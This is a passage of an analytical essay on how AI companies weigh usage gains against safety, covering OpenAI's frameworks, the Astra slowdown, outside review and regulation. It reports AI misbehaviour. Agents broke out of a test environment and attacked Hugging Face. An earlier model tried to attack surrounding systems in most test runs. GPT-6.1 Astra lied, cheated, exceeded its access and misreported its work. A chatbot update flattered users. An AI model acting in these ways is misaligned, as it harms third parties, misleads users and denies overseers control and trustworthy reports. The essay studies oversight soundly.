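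Executives will sometimes have good reasons to overrule an objection, and requiring a written explanation makes them state those reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to severe risks, requires a written justification for accepting a model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. For an update like HH, an executive might have written, "Testers think this version flatters people. I am releasing it because users prefer it, and I will withdraw it if graders find flattery in more than 12 percent of answers." The company could easily check that note a week later. It would learn very little from a note written after the launch, or from one that says only "we considered all feedback".

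Pay can undermine all of these protections. Suppose a product manager gets a $100,000 bonus if daily users rise by 5 percent by the end of the year. Releasing a popular update to more users raises the chance of that from 30 to 60 percent, but the update also has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm. The wider release is worth an average of $30,000 to the manager, while the expected harm is $1 million.

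Taking back the manager's bonus after a serious incident barely helps, because the manager would lose it in only 2 percent of cases and widening the update would still be worth $28,800. It is better to remove the usage target from the manager's pay, or to tie the bonus to guardrail metrics that the company measures every month. Neither change would remove the pressure completely, because many employees of AI companies own shares, presumably including some who review safety. Published accounts do not show whether anyone's bonus depended on OpenAI's growth target for late 2025.

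### The clause about competitors

The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the shorter, less strict version in OpenAI's announcement of the framework, which said that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements".

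A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers. But the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40 percent. OpenAI could drop to 45 percent and still be more protective than the rival, although 55 attempts in 100 would then succeed on its model instead of 5. The condition about overall risk should prevent this unless nearly all of those attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model, but OpenAI itself estimates how many would have.

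The clause still appears to be in force in December 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, does not contain it. But OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and it relied on the older framework again when it released Astra in September. It has promised a revision but does not seem to have published one. California law requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may limit how far the company could use the clause. OpenAI has not publicly indicated that it has used the clause.

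Rivals' behavior could still influence the decision if the clause were deleted. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic and Google have also made allowances for what their competitors do. In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and argued for regulation. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped the policy's central promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The policy still has thresholds, including one for AI-accelerated research that applies even if Anthropic only expects the acceleration. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities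 filing that it had met that threshold based on its expectations. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required an internal body to approve the safety case for a model that had reached a dangerous capability level before the model's general release. In the same document, Google warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

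OpenAI has since proposed rules that would apply to several companies. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Common rules would weaken the case for a competitor clause, but OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or how to pass it.

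### The slowing of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but a few weeks later OpenAI found that Astra might be its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
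| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

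Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 percent.

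The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, three and a half weeks before concluding that it had. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level the day after reaching that conclusion. OpenAI then restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at launch.

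The framework's wording was stricter, however. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the activities that failed its new security rules and continued others. It could argue that those rules were the standard, or that it did not yet know whether Astra was Critical. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI therefore wrote the detailed requirements when it already had a nearly finished model, which is the situation that thresholds fixed in advance are supposed to prevent.

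OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Its posts do not include the original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The evidence for release included a test of whether models would try to attack surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of runs in the post reporting these results. If there were 100, Astra's true rate in such tests could be as high as 3 percent, by the rule of three.

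### GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether these decisions resisted usage gains

In late September OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the dishonesty and overreach described earlier. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala reports Jain's explanation that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one for dishonesty and one for overreach.

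These two decisions show that OpenAI will accept delay and expense because of a bad safety result. They are much weaker evidence that it would give up a gain in usage. OpenAI based both on internal tests before public release, when there was no rise in the return rate to give up. Safety and sales staff also had reason to agree, because businesses do not want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work. With HH, by contrast, the flattery that worried the testers was probably part of what users liked.

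The cost of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also limited because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Outside scrutiny may have influenced both decisions. TechSpot noted that the 18 August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI had first slowed Astra on 7 August, before his threat, so the threat cannot explain the original decision. The Hugging Face attack came before both the slowdown and the threat. The pressure had grown by the time of the GPT-6.1 decision, because OpenAI had disclosed six more safety incidents on 16 September, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. A company preparing to sell shares also has a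 commercial reason to avoid another scandal. These pressures don't make the decisions wrong, but OpenAI might decide differently once public attention fades.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, during Altman's "code red" over Google's Gemini 3. Schechner and colleagues reported that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model, which is different from wanting more safety work. GPT-5.2 then scored better than its predecessor on self-harm and mental health, so the decision may have been right. Still, it shows that competition could outweigh a request for more time that no formal threshold supported, whereas the employees who wanted to hold Astra could cite a written rule.

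Better evidence of independence would be a company withholding an update before the public complained, because safety staff objected, even though its own A/B test showed higher usage. OpenAI came closest in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, though it restored the old model for paying users within days. A company that wants credit for resisting usage gains could publish an anonymized list of the popular updates it withheld, with the measured gain and the reason for each.

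### Outside review

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but did not want to depend on the company's goodwill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, said such decisions needed independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

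A good outside reviewer can find errors that a company's employees have an incentive to overlook, and can report them without risking a promotion. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

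METR's judgment matters for release decisions because a correct but weakly supported conclusion about one model may be wrong about the next. If a model is safe because of what it cannot do, each improvement makes it less safe. A company under commercial pressure could easily repeat last year's conclusion because nothing bad had happened.

The review also shows the limits of outside access. METR saw examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version. In November METR assessed how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. This may be a sound reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's account of that evidence instead of Anthropic's.

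OpenAI began its own pilot in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The assessors are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publishing findings. These procedures address weaknesses in the arrangement, since a reviewer who hopes to be hired by the company, or who needs its permission to publish, is not fully independent. METR's work for both companies suggests that there are few capable reviewers.

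Those stated subjects do not include the effect of engagement on release decisions. To assess that effect, a reviewer would need to see the A/B results, the testers' objections and the final decision for, say, 20 randomly chosen updates. The reviewer could then count how often the company released an update over an objection, and how often those objections later proved right. Random selection is important because a company that chose the updates itself could leave out the embarrassing ones.

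### Regulators, state lawsuits and bills in Congress

Government pressure on the companies increased during 2026. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and had said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. States have also sued OpenAI, and New York has subpoenaed data on engagement and retention.

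By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

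| Pressure | What it concerns | Would it reach a change in a chatbot's tone? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Yes, but usually after release |
| State lawsuits | Breaches of state law, such as consumer protection | Yes, if the state can show that the company broke the law |
| New York's subpoena | Engagement and retention data | Yes, because such a change can move these figures |
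| Bills in Congress | Dangerous advanced models | Probably not |

The bills would give the government the strongest power, since it could stop a release before anyone was harmed. But they are meant for models that could cause disasters, and a regulator checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks would have little reason to block an update like HH. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but a user whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may not count as a third party.

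Consumer protection law is broader because it also applies to models that can't help anyone build a weapon. A company may have deceived its customers if it advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers while its staff are warning that it isn't. These cases can be slow, though. The verdict in New Mexico's case against Meta came more than two years after the state sued. Fines for past conduct can still change a company's next decision if its executives expect them, and a court can also control future decisions directly. For example, the New Mexico judge's five-year order lets outsiders block Meta from loosening its protections for teenagers, a power that few of the voluntary arrangements give them.

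New York's subpoena could give investigators retention data to compare with the dates of updates and complaints, a comparison a company should have made itself. The data alone would not show that a company based its decision on usage, since an update released for good reasons can also gain users. Investigators would also need the release notes, objections and messages around the decision, if staff had written them down.

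### Whether lawsuits discourage honest records

Several of the protections above depend on staff writing candidly, which lawsuits discourage. In its lawsuit against Meta, New Mexico used internal messages to show what the company's leaders knew. If a safety manager writes that a feature will probably hurt teenagers, a plaintiff can read that to a jury. Company lawyers may then advise staff to raise concerns by telephone, or to send everything through the legal department to keep it confidential.

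Keeping a record of concerns can put the more careful company at a disadvantage in a lawsuit. Suppose two companies have equally risky products. One logs 500 concerns in a year and fixes 480, leaving its users much safer than those of the other, which tells staff not to keep a log. If someone sues, the first company has to explain 20 written warnings that it did not act on, while the second has none to explain.

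This argument has limits, partly because written records can also help a company. Meta's spokesman relied on internal documents to argue that Zuckerberg had wanted restrictions on explicit chatbots, and a written reason for overruling an objection may persuade a judge that executives took the objection seriously. A company that keeps no records will also struggle to find its own faults. Without lawsuits, leaders who ignore warnings would have less to fear, and the public would know far less about Meta's chatbots. Nobody can count the warnings that staff decided not to write, so it is hard to measure how much candor lawsuits prevent.

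Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting some records but not the conduct they describe. In US aviation, pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a tester's written objection as proof of fault, while leaving the company fully liable for the harm. It would also make cases like New Mexico's harder to prove, since that case depended on messages of this kind. A narrower version could protect the objection only if the company had investigated it within a set time.

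Until then, fear of lawsuits is more likely to suppress testers' concerns than usage data. A tester can choose not to write down that the new version feels wrong. But software records the return rate automatically, and the company needs that figure to run its business, so it will be available at every release meeting.
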